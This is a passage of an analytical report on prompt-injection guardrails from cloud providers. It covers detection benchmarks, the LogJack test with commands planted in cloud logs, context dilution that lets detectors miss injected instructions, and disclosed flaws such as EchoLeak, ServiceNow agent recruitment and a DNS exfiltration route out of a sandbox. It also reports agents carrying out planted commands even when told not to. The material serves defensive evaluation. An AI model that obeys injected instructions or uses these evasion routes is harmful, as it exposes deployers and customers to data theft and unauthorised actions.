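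Failing open is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, since a short outage would otherwise stop it from answering. It is the wrong choice for the refund agent, because customers can wait an hour for a £40 refund. The retailer can make its own program fail closed by calling the REST API first and holding the email until it gets a complete result, but it then has to write code that the integrations were supposed to make unnecessary.

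### What a central minimum is worth

The minimum settings guard against a common failure, in which one team forgets a filter or sets it too leniently. The head office can set the minimum once, and Model Armor rejects templates that fall short of it. This is useful as long as the head office also controls who can override the minimum and turns on scanning in every project.

Model Armor's company-wide minimum settings don't protect an agent from data that bypasses Model Armor. If a team connects the refund agent to a mailbox through another company's MCP server, the settings will remain in force, but the emails will no longer be screened. The head office therefore needs a list of each agent's tools and the route each tool's responses take to the model. It could also require all agents to send their traffic through Agent Gateway, although documents would still need separate scanning.

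A common minimum also imposes the same false positives on every team. In September 2026, Google introduced exclusion rules in preview, which let a template exempt certain words or patterns that cause false positives. The retailer could exempt phrases found in ordinary complaints, but this might also let through an attack with the same wording.

### "Shared fate" and the customer's share

Google Cloud's product page, *Model Armor*, promises "comprehensive protections" against prompt injection, but Google's description of responsibilities on its agent platform calls security "a shared responsibility". Google protects the infrastructure, secures the platform and supplies security tools. Customers secure their own applications, test them for vulnerabilities, control access and monitor for incidents. The description does not assign responsibility for prompt injection to either side, but the refund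 agent is the retailer's application, so the division is close to Amazon's.

Google also uses the phrase "shared fate". On its general cloud security page, Google argues that shared responsibility "stops short" of helping customers achieve better security, and it offers shared fate as an improvement. Under this approach, Google supplies recommended configurations, ready-made secure designs and continuing help. On an undated page about AI risk, Google Cloud also applies the phrase to customers who build their own models. But Google Cloud's (2025) paper on its Secure AI Framework bases its advice on "the shared responsibility model for AI security". For each control, the paper separates "What we do" from "What you should consider", which covers the optional tools and settings that customers should add.

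Google's main argument for shared fate is that misconfiguration causes most cloud breaches, so customers should start from a secure configuration. Model Armor only partly meets that standard. Inspecting without blocking is a sensible way to begin, but a retailer that never runs the second command, which turns on blocking, will log attacks but still let them through.

Google also does not share the loss from a wrong refund under shared fate. The programme includes cyber insurance, but Munich Re and Allianz provide it. The retailer can get a quote by sharing data about its cloud security with them, but would have to check whether the policy covers a payment that its own agent made.

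## A 2025 test of three cloud platforms with chat prompts

Amazon, Microsoft and Google document what their prompt-attack detectors scan, but a retailer has to look elsewhere for how many attacks the detectors catch. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports an early outside test by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that advertises its own AI security products in the article. Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025, and the providers have changed their guardrails since then, so the scores don't describe any current product. They are still useful for working out what a pair of error rates would mean for a business whose traffic is mostly harmless.

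### 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks

Unit 42 compared the built-in guardrails of three large cloud platforms without naming them. It used the same language model on each platform, so that any difference in the results would come from the guardrails. It turned on every filter for harmful content and prompt attacks and used the strictest settings.

The 1,000 harmless prompts came from four datasets and included general knowledge questions, mathematics, requests to review Python code, and requests for images. Some used alarming words innocently, such as a question about the history of the War on Drugs. The 123 attacks came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks. Unit 42 selected them from 300 prompts because human reviewers had judged them successful in the past.

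| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the input filter stopped (of 123) | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Harmless prompts the input filter blocked (of 1,000) | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Jailbreaks the output filter stopped | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Platform 2 had the best balance between stopping jailbreaks and allowing harmless prompts. Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Because the test included only 123 attacks, both detection rates are uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so the difference of two jailbreaks could be chance.

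Unit 42 reports that Platform 1's input filter stopped 65 of 123 jailbreaks and missed 51, which leaves seven unaccounted for. The filter's detection rate was therefore between 53% and 59%, depending on how many of those seven it stopped.

### Why the output filters stopped so few

An output filter can stop a jailbreak only if the jailbreak gets past the input filter and the model then writes a harmful answer. Stopping only two, one or none of 123 jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that an output filter is useless. On Platform 3, nine jailbreaks got past the input filter, and the model refused or answered harmlessly every time. The output filter had nothing to stop, so its score of zero doesn't measure how good it was.

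Unit 42 also ran the 123 jailbreaks with the input filters switched off. The model itself refused 109 of them, even though all 123 had worked before, and gave harmful answers to the other 14. Platform 1's output filter blocked nine of those answers, Platform 2's blocked 13 and Platform 3's blocked eight. Platform 3 had the strictest input filter but the weakest output filter in this run, though with only 14 answers, each one changes a filter's block rate by seven percentage points.

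The refusals also affect what the input filters' scores mean. If the model behaved the same way in both runs, it would have answered only 14 of the 123 jailbreaks. At least 98 of the 112 that Platform 2's input filter stopped would then have failed without the filter. The other 14 matter most, but a detection rate counts every jailbreak equally. With the input filters on, Unit 42 counted five harmful answers on Platform 1 and none on the other two platforms.

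The refund agent's model is likely to provide less protection than the models in the test, because the jailbreaks asked for things like hacking instructions, not refunds. Unit 42 ran content filters and prompt-attack detectors together and does not report which of them stopped each jailbreak. Content filters could have stopped many of the jailbreaks, but they would miss a polite email asking for £40. Platform 3's 92% detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a prompt-attack detector alone would catch that email.

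### Ten attacks in 10,000 requests

Attacks made up 11% of the prompts in the test. A real business would normally see a much smaller share. Suppose the retailer's support chat receives 10,000 requests a day and ten of them are attacks. The share of blocked requests that are really attacks is

a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f),

where a is the share of all requests that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. For Platform 2, a is 0.001, d is 0.91 and f is 0.006, which gives about 13%.

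| | Attacks stopped per day | Harmless requests blocked per day | Attacks among blocked prompts in the test | Attacks among blocked requests in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | About 5 | About 10 | 98% | 35% |
| Platform 2 | About 9 | About 60 | 95% | 13% |
| Platform 3 | About 9 | About 1,300 | 47% | 0.7% |

The filters are equally accurate in both settings, and only the share of attacks has changed. Spending one minute on each request that Platform 3 blocked would take an employee almost 22 hours a day, and the employee would read about 140 harmless requests for every attack. The same work would take just over an hour a day for Platform 2.

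Even if Platform 3 really is slightly better at detection, it would stop only one more attack than Platform 2 every six days and block about 7,500 more harmless requests in that time. This would clearly not be worthwhile to prevent a wrong £40 refund, but it might be worth considering for an agent that can transfer a company's savings.

The estimate for Platform 1 is uncertain because it is based on a single error. One error in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.6%, or 2 to 56 blocked requests a day. The test therefore doesn't establish that Platform 1 disturbs fewer customers than Platform 2.

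False positives also depend on what customers write. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code. The input filters of Platforms 1 and 2 blocked no harmless prompts except code reviews. Unit 42 does not give the number of prompts of each kind, but if the test included 250 mathematics questions and 250 code reviews, Platform 3 would have blocked 38% of the mathematics questions, 10% of the code reviews and about 2% of the rest. At those rates, it would block about 3,800 of every 10,000 harmless requests to a mathematics tutoring service, but only about 220 of every 10,000 to a retailer whose customers never ask about mathematics or code.

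### What the test left out

Unit 42 tested only chat, sending each prompt as user input in a single message. It didn't test agents that call tools, so the test didn't cover hidden instructions in an email returned by a tool, which is how an outsider would attack the refund agent. It also didn't test attacks spread over several messages, each of which might look harmless on its own.

The test used strict settings rather than the defaults, which was a fair way to find out what the filters could do. A deployer that keeps the defaults may be running fewer filters at more lenient thresholds, so it would probably block fewer harmless requests and miss more attacks than the platforms did in this test.

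The test's most serious omission is an attacker who adapts. The 123 jailbreaks were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can change a blocked prompt and try again. If each attempt had an independent 93% chance of being stopped, as on Platform 3, at least one of ten attempts would still get through about half the time. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) evaded all six detectors they tested, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, with success rates of up to 100%.

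### Public test sets and new prompts

Filter developers can download JailbreakBench and train on it. A filter may therefore score high on the benchmark's prompts because it was trained on them or on very similar ones.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. A deployer that chose by accuracy on the public prompts would have picked Qwen3Guard, although Granite-Guardian was more accurate on the new ones.

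Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. By Young's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a lenient model could get many of the public prompts right just by allowing them. By a rough estimate from these totals, Qwen3Guard's detection rate on harmful prompts alone still drops from about 90% to between 29% and 36%. But LlamaGuard-3-8B, whose published scores are 51.1% and 24.8%, detects only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. The public scores therefore overstate the performance of the models that did best on them, but Young's conclusion that all the models got substantially worse goes too far.

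Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, so they may be harder than those a typical deployer would face. The study also can't prove that any model was trained on the public prompts.

Another explanation doesn't require a model to have seen the test prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, trained classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless texts. Some contain only attacks and others only harmless texts. If every text in an archive of office email is harmless, a classifier can label them all correctly by recognising office email, without learning anything about attacks.

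To measure this effect, Fomin held back one dataset at a time, trained classifiers on the others, and tested them on the one held back. Fomin measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless text. Classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in standard testing, which means they put one pair in 250 in the wrong order. On datasets left out of training, their AUC was 0.912, or about one wrong pair in 11. Across four models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points, and none of the standard remedies Fomin tried closed it.

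Unit 42's test may have this problem because its jailbreaks and harmless prompts came from different datasets. A filter trained on similar datasets could have distinguished many of them by style. The retailer's customers write in their own styles, so the retailer shouldn't expect the same accuracy on their emails.

### Tests that name the services

*Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, June 2026) tested four commercial services, at or near their default settings, on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of which were harmful.

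| Service | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% |
| Azure Content Safety with Prompt Shields | 63.8% | 10.9% |
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% |

Sendín ranked Cisco first by F1 score. Sendín names no sponsor for the test, but Sendín's employer, the Belgian AI company ML6, has a commercial tie to Cisco. Two months earlier, ML6 (2026) had announced that it was joining Cisco's design partner programme for AI Defense and would contribute to the development of Cisco's AI security products. Cisco promotes the result on its blog as an "independent benchmark" and doesn't mention the partnership. A retailer choosing between these services should know about the partnership, though it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

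Most flags in the retailer's support chat would be false alarms. In the test, 76% of the prompts that Google flagged were harmful. But if only ten in 10,000 requests were attacks, the same error rates would mean that about one in 180 requests flagged by Google was an attack. For Cisco, it would be about one in 106.

Cisco also reports false positive rates of 2.3% to 5.8% from its own test in nine languages, and argues that the rate would be much lower in live use because most live traffic is benign. But a false positive rate is the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged, so rarer attacks don't lower it. The rate would be lower in live use only if harmless live messages were easier to recognise than those in the test.

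AWS's results were very different in a second test, from April 2026. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 1,018 prompts from eight public datasets for *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*. They work for the company that makes DKnownAI Guard, which came first in their test, catching 96.5% of harmful prompts. Lakera Guard caught 95.3%, AWS 87.2% and Azure 83.9%. The company's staff also decided which prompts counted as harmful.

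AWS thus caught 87.2% of harmful prompts in one test and 32.7% in another published within two months of it. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. Li and colleagues used public prompts, which filter builders may have trained on. They also counted a prompt as caught if any filter flagged it, including the filters for hate and violence, and many of their prompts asked for harmful content. Sendín used Dutch prompts and concentrated on attacks such as prompt injection. ML6's *Language is the weakest link in AI security* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up test, the same four services performed noticeably worse outside English.

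Even the ranking of the services changes from test to test. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, also used default settings. On its first set of prompts, AWS was the best at blocking malicious prompts, and Azure never flagged a legitimate one. AWS, Azure and Google each blocked between 95% and 97% of attacks from an automated testing tool. In Sendín's test, by contrast, AWS was the worst at catching attacks, and Azure flagged more than a tenth of the harmless prompts.

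False positive rates vary just as widely. Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless prompts used by Li and colleagues. In *BELLS-O* (2026), Lakera Guard caught 92% of the attacks in two categories, but it and another product, LLM Guard, flagged between 41% and 64% of the harmless prompts there.

A common test might make such figures comparable. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the testing company NSS Labs has published a framework for independent tests of guardrails. The security company F5 supported the work, as did AWS and Microsoft, whose products such tests would cover.

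### How a deployer can measure a closed guardrail

Since published scores vary so much, the retailer needs to measure how well the provider's classifier works on the retailer's own traffic. It can't inspect the classifier, but it can test it with texts that have known correct answers.

To measure false positives, the retailer could collect several hundred genuine emails, including some that are angry, in other languages, or contain phrases such as "ignore my last message". If the guardrail flags none of 300 randomly chosen harmless emails, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 emails a day, that could still mean up to 100 wrongly blocked emails, so a busy retailer would want a larger sample.

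Missed attacks are harder to measure because they are rare. With Platform 2's error rates, about 9,930 of the 10,000 daily requests would pass. On average only one of those would be an attack, and someone would have to read nearly all of them to find it. The retailer should instead write its own attacks, aimed at what its agent can do, and send them along the same route as a customer's email. With a hundred different attacks, it could estimate the detection rate to within about ten percentage points.

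Young recommends testing with prompts that don't come from public datasets, so the retailer should keep its attacks private. It should also repeat the test regularly, because providers update their classifiers, and check that its contract allows the test. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing.

Some deployers are not allowed to read what their users write. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman of Microsoft studied this case in *CorrectGuard* (2026). They gave a second model the user's text and the guardrail's verdict, and had it judge whether the verdict was correct. The second model had been trained on labelled public data, and they tested it on datasets it had not seen.

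Three downloadable guardrails served as stand-ins for closed ones. Averaged across the datasets, they missed 46% to 59% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless texts. The weakest guardrail was right 58% of the time, and the best checking model correctly judged 84% of that guardrail's verdicts. The gains were smaller for the two stronger guardrails.

A retailer could use such a checker to choose which verdicts to send to a slower, more expensive model. In the best cases, Faulkner and colleagues could accept 37.5% to 52% of the verdicts, and 15% of those were wrong. That is a high error rate, although their data contained a far larger share of attacks than a retailer's inbox would.

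The checker is much less useful for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average, and Faulkner and colleagues advise against treating its scores as estimates of accuracy in live use. A retailer that can't read its customers' emails would therefore still have to send its own test attacks to find out how many the guardrail misses.

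## A 2026 test with instructions hidden in cloud logs

Most published tests send guardrails chat prompts, but an outsider would reach the refund agent through a tool response. LogJack, a benchmark Shah published in April 2026, tests this route with an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems. The agent reads logs, the records software keeps of requests and errors, and some of these logs contain a planted instruction to run a command. The cloud guardrails flagged almost none of these instructions in the logs, although they detected the same instructions when given them without the surrounding log.

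Suppose the retailer's web shop stops taking orders and an engineer asks such an agent to find out why. The agent requests recent log entries and receives them as a tool response. The log records some of what visitors send to the shop, so an outsider can put text in it without access to the retailer's systems. If the agent also repairs faults, it can run commands on those systems, so an instruction planted in the log could cost the retailer far more than £40.

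### What the guardrails flagged

LogJack has 42 items from five categories of cloud log. Of these, 32 contain an attack and 10 are harmless controls. Shah ran eight models under three system prompts, with five trials per item, giving 160 attack trials for each model and prompt. The test software intercepted the models' commands instead of running them. The guardrails recorded their results without blocking anything, so Shah could score the guardrails and the models separately.

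| Guardrail | Attacks flagged | True rates compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | 1 of 32 | 0.1% to 16% |
| Google's Model Armor | 0 of 32 | 0% to 11% |
| An open-source detector from the company Protect AI | 1 of 32 | 0.1% to 16% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Not applicable | None |

The one attack that Prompt Shields flagged was the most obvious in the set. The test has too few items to rank the three detectors, since a difference of one detection could easily be chance, but it does show that all three did badly. Even at a detection rate of 16%, the top of its range, Prompt Shields would miss about five of every six attacks like these.

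Shah marked Amazon's guardrail as not applicable because it did not inspect tool results, which AWS describes as a design limit. Shah nevertheless writes in the abstract that the guardrails of all three clouds largely failed to detect the planted instructions. For Amazon, this result reflects what the guardrail inspected, and the accuracy of its classifier remains unknown. A retailer that relied on an attached guardrail would have been equally exposed on any of the three clouds. On Amazon, the retailer could have tried sending the log to the detector, but Google's detector had already scanned the log and found nothing.

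### The same instruction, alone and in context

A classifier scores the whole text it receives, and in a log the planted instruction may be one sentence among hundreds of ordinary entries. The classifier can miss it because it never learned to recognise that kind of attack, or because the surrounding text outweighs the instruction. The guardrails in LogJack detected the same instructions on their own, so the surrounding text must explain most of their misses.

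Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, measured this effect in downloadable detectors. They work for Ivo AI, which uses AI to review contracts, and their attacks try to make an AI reviewer misreport a contract's contents. They scored each attack alone and then inserted it into 60 contracts. The table covers the four attacks that most resemble attacks on a chatbot. Its third column counts only cases where the detector flagged the attack alone but did not flag the original contract.

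| Detector | Attacks flagged alone | The same attacks flagged inside contracts | Harmless insertions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 1 | 3 of 4 | 2% | 0% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 4 of 4 | 9% | 9% |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% | 3% |
| Wolf Defender | 3 of 4 | 67% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version), from Meta | 2 of 4 | 90% | 0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 4 of 4 | 99% | 38% |

The first version of Protect AI's detector behaved much like the guardrails in LogJack. It recognised three of the four attacks when they were shown alone, but almost never inside a contract. Prompt Guard 2 recognised only two of the attacks alone, but it still flagged those two in 90% of cases inside a contract, so this loss of detection is not inevitable. Horizon-Labs appears to do best, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless insertions, so it was partly reacting to the change in the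 contract.

Some attacks were hard to detect even without the surrounding text. Of five other attacks, which read more like ordinary contract clauses, no detector that left most clean contracts unflagged recognised more than two in isolation. LogJack's result in isolation rules out this explanation for missed instructions only where the guardrails detected the same instructions alone.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) used emails and tables to test whether long surrounding text can hide an instruction from version 2 of Protect AI's detector. Instructions with no harmful wording averaged 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside a document. When surrounded by 600 characters of text, the same instructions scored 0.007 if the text was coherent and 0.600 if it was meaningless filler. Since the length was the same, this detector responds to how ordinary the surrounding text looks. Logs are also full of ordinary-looking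 text, so the same effect could explain some of the misses in LogJack, but the cloud providers' own classifiers may work differently.

Biswas found that lowering the threshold would do little to catch more attacks. The three detectors in the study usually scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless, far below the threshold. Biswas also used the harmless documents to set a threshold for Protect AI's detector at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector still missed 98% to 99% of the attacks, because it often scored the harmless documents as high as the attacks.

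Many of the attacks that Protect AI's detector missed worked when Biswas ran them against a small open model without other defences. They succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 46% for the attacks the detector caught, a difference that could be chance. About 64% of the successful attacks had passed the detector.

Training on the missed attacks might not help either. The training data for PIGuard included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in simulated retail data, but only as short prompts. Inside tool responses, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks in its training data and 55.8% of the others. To detect instructions in logs, a provider probably has to train its classifier on whole logs that contain them, which a customer cannot do for a closed service.

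How often a detector flags harmless text also depends on the form of the text. In Liu's tests, version 2 of Protect AI's detector flagged 30.1% of harmless tool responses in one benchmark and 66.9% in another, while version 1 flagged 3.5% and 5.1%. If version 2 flagged logs at even the lower of its two rates, it would have flagged about ten of LogJack's 32 attacks by accident. Shah's detector flagged only one, so either Shah used version 1 or version 2 flags logs much less often than other tool responses.

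### Smaller pieces and larger models

If a guardrail detects an instruction only when it stands alone, the retailer could split the log and scan each entry separately. This would remove most of the distracting context, but each additional scan could raise a false alarm. An outage can produce 1,000 log entries in minutes. If all of them were harmless and the false positive rate were 0.1% per entry, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors.

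Some detectors are also less reliable on short texts. When Heimann and colleagues tested the detectors on fragments of ordinary contracts, an earlier Prompt Guard model flagged 64-token fragments 37 percentage points more often than 96-token fragments. Two other detectors flagged almost every fragment of about 24 tokens or more. The retailer would therefore have to measure false positives on single entries from its own logs before using a detector to block anything.

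A large language model can do better as a detector, because a developer can ask it what a passage is meant to achieve and whom it addresses. Heimann and colleagues had a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screen the contracts and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, check whatever Haiku flagged. Together they caught 90% of the attacks meant to direct the review and flagged no clean commercial contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. Heimann and colleagues wrote most of the attacks themselves and did not measure the delay from screening, which would matter to an engineer waiting for an answer during an outage.

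Smaller models were much weaker detectors. The two that Liu tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, caught between 54% and 78% of injections in simulated agent tasks at a 1% false positive rate. Biswas tested the same 7-billion-parameter model with a threshold that allowed 1% false positives on harmless chat prompts, and it missed 80.5% of one group of injections in documents. The model still ranked attacks above harmless documents about 91% of the time, so a threshold chosen on the deployer's own documents should catch more. Injections can also mislead the detector. When Biswas added text aimed at it, its miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%.

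The detector has to be a separate step, because a model can recognise an attack and still obey it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) had fifteen models classify web pages and, separately, work on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it. A second call to the agent's own model might therefore have stopped about three-quarters of these failures, but it would also have raised false alarms, since even strong detectors rejected many harmless pages.

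### The model mattered more than the filter

Under LogJack's *active* prompt, which lets the agent apply fixes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out none of the planted commands word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B carried out 86.2%. Six of the eight models accepted an attack that would have let an outsider run their own code on the system. When the *passive* prompt told the agents not to execute fixes, the rate fell to 0% for most models, but Llama still carried out 30% of the commands.

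These results allow a rough comparison of the retailer's options. The second row is calculated. Each attack had five trials, so blocking the one attack that Prompt Shields flagged could have prevented at most five commands.

| Set-up | Planted commands carried out, of 160 |
|---|---|
| Llama, allowed to apply fixes | 138 |
| The same, with Prompt Shields set to block | At least 133 |
| Llama, told not to execute fixes | 48 |
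| Claude Sonnet 4.6, allowed to apply fixes | 0 |

Changing the model or the instructions thus did far more than the filter could have. Even a model that scored zero could have a true rate as high as 11% on similar attacks if it reacts the same way each time, because the 160 trials repeat only 32 attacks. Performance may also not carry over to other tasks. In *BrowseSafe++*, the newer Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5.

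The score also counts only commands that a model copied exactly. Shah saw models remove an obviously malicious part of a command and carry out the rest, and the score presumably excludes those cases. The published rates may therefore understate how often the planted text influenced an agent.

### Instructions are not permissions

The passive prompt is a request to the model, and Llama did not follow it 48 times. If the retailer instead gave the agent an account that could read logs but change nothing, the cloud platform would block any planted command to alter the system, whichever model issued it. An agent that has to make repairs could have permission to restart the web shop but not to install software or delete data.

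Read-only access does not prevent every kind of harm. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested attacks on models that summarise security logs for human analysts. Attacks meant to conceal activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three models. An agent with read-only access can still wrongly report that nothing happened, so the retailer would also need ordinary monitoring that doesn't pass through the model.

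Permissions also settle cases that a text classifier can't. Real error messages often suggest a repair, and an engineer who tells an agent to fix a fault may want it to follow the suggestion. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes a similar point with 8,400 emails, some asserting authority and others neutral. Two versions of Prompt Guard distinguished them little better than chance, or worse. Sending the requested message was inappropriate when the user had authorised only reading, and almost always appropriate when the user had authorised action.

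The same objection applies to LogJack. If a planted command looked like a normal repair, a model that ran it under the active prompt may have done roughly what its user asked. The 86.2% therefore partly reflects how much freedom the prompt gave the agent. The objection doesn't apply to a model that let an outsider run a program, or to one that acted after being told not to.

### One author and 32 attacks

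Shah wrote the items and graded the results alone. The grading leaves limited room for bias, because the guardrails issued their own verdicts and a command either matches the planted one or doesn't. The choice of items matters more, because one person's attacks may be unusually hard or easy to detect, and the confidence intervals account only for chance.

The ten harmless controls are too few to measure a guardrail's false positive rate. A guardrail that flagged none of them could still wrongly flag up to 31% of harmless inputs, so a retailer couldn't use LogJack to decide whether a guardrail would interrupt too many investigations.

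Later work also points to the general danger, but it does not repeat the guardrail measurements. Karanjai and colleagues used a much larger set of 12,847 entries, of which 2,569 were malicious. A combination of input filtering, stricter prompts and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a residual vulnerability of 8.4%. SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports an August 2026 demonstration in which researchers at the security company Tenet used planted error logs to mislead agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry.

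### Changes since April 2026

Google replied to Shah's report of the failure and has since replaced its detector. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists a new prompt injection model on 25 May, with better detection and fewer false positives, and a minor update on 18 September to address reported false positives. Google gives no detection rates for either, so Shah's result of zero applies to the old detector, and it is unclear how well the new one works.

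Google Cloud first offered the new model to customers' templates set to use the latest version. Templates set to the stable version did not receive it until September in most regions, and those fixed to one of the two older versions generally have to move by 17 December. Google's announcement of its October improvement for Workspace content does not mention cloud logs.

Amazon's guardrails can now check tool responses at its gateway, so a new test could score them. AWS also lets customers run the prompt injection check separately from the jailbreak and prompt leakage checks, so testers would be able to see which one had flagged a log. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that it regularly adds defences to Prompt Shields as new types of attack appear, so its detector may also have changed.

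Shah published the benchmark and the test software, so a retailer could run them against its current guardrail. Because the items are public, the retailer should also place unpublished attacks in its own logs and score each one alone and within the log. If the guardrail detects an attack only when it stands alone, the classifier can recognise the instruction but can't be relied on to find it in a log.

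## How providers classed reported failures

A retailer that finds a blind spot in its guardrail can report it to the provider, but the response depends largely on whether the provider treats the report as a vulnerability. Of four failures that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026, Microsoft accepted one as a vulnerability and repaired it. ServiceNow and Amazon each said the reported behaviour was intended, and Google said the fourth failure was outside its reward programme.

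A provider that accepts a report may also give the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that security teams use to track known flaws. Microsoft, Google and Amazon assign CVE numbers for their own products, so the company whose product failed usually decides whether the failure is listed.

| Product | Provider's answer | Who could have fixed it | What the provider did | How customers learned of it | CVE number |
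|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Critical vulnerability | Microsoft | Fixed its own servers | Microsoft's notice, after the fix | CVE-2025-32711 |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Intended behaviour | ServiceNow, by changing its defaults; customers, by changing their settings | Clarified its documentation | The researcher's article and the documentation | None known |
| Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter | Intended behaviour | Amazon; customers could also switch to another network mode | Changed its documentation, then fixed the product after publication | The researchers' article and the documentation | None known |
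| Google Model Armor | Out of scope | Google | Later released a new detector | The researcher's paper | None known |

### A leak that Microsoft repaired

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, told Microsoft about a flaw called EchoLeak. An outsider could have used the flaw to extract a company's data without any employee clicking on anything, even though Copilot had a classifier to detect injected instructions. Windows Central reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and that customers did not need to do anything.

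Microsoft published the CVE record on 11 June. It describes the flaw in one sentence as a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information, according to the copy in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for severity. NIST scored it 7.5 because it judged that the damage stayed within the vulnerable product and altered no data. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

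Responsibility was unusually clear in this case. Copilot is a finished application, and Microsoft tagged it in the record as an "exclusively hosted service", meaning customers have no copy to update. Microsoft's decision to tell customers only after the fix was also defensible. An earlier notice would have let cautious companies restrict Copilot's access to their files, but it would also have alerted attackers.

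The record is much less useful to a company that builds its own agents. Microsoft doesn't mention the classifier in it, so a retailer that relies on Prompt Shields couldn't tell whether its own detector had the same weakness.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number, and in October 2025 it gave another to a command injection flaw in Copilot for Word (GCVE, 2025).

### Defaults that ServiceNow intended

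ServiceNow sells software for handling support tickets and other office work, and its Now Assist agents can read tickets, change records and send emails. AppOmni, a security company, found that text planted in a ticket could turn a harmless task into a harmful one by bringing in more powerful agents. In one test, a user with permission only to create tickets obtained the contents of a ticket they had no right to read. In other tests, the attack gave a malicious user administrator rights or emailed records out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

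The agents normally work with the privileges of the person who starts them, which is why the damage could be so large. If an administrator asks an agent to summarise a stranger's ticket, the stranger's text can influence an agent with administrator rights. This goes against the principle David C cites, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it processes.

Three defaults made the attack possible. The available language models let agents find one another, ServiceNow grouped agents in the same channel into one team, and it made each published agent visible to the others. AppOmni reports that customers often didn't realise their agents were on the same team.

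When AppOmni contacted ServiceNow, the company confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reports the same reply. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, ServiceNow planned no change to the product. Aaron Costello, who found the problem for AppOmni, agreed that it "isn't a bug in the AI" and called it expected behaviour under certain default settings.

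Customers therefore had to protect themselves. AppOmni advises them to put agents with different duties on separate teams and to run powerful tools in supervised mode, where a person reviews each action before it runs. Both measures need only ServiceNow's own settings. AppOmni also recommends monitoring, for which it sells a product.

ServiceNow's agents behaved as intended, but the defaults may still have been unsafe. A customer who never opened the settings page had not chosen to let its agents recruit one another. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* include an "Insecure by default" category, which covers excessive default permissions and pays up to $3,133.70. ServiceNow's defaults might have qualified under a similar rule.

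### A sandbox with a way out

Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs programs for agents. The refund agent could use it to analyse a month of complaints. Its sandbox mode was meant to keep these programs off the internet, and AWS had advertised "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that a program in the sandbox could still exchange data with an outsider. If the interpreter had access to customer records, an attacker who got a program to run there could have stolen them.

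The gap was in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. AWS had left these lookups on, and its view of the problem changed several times:

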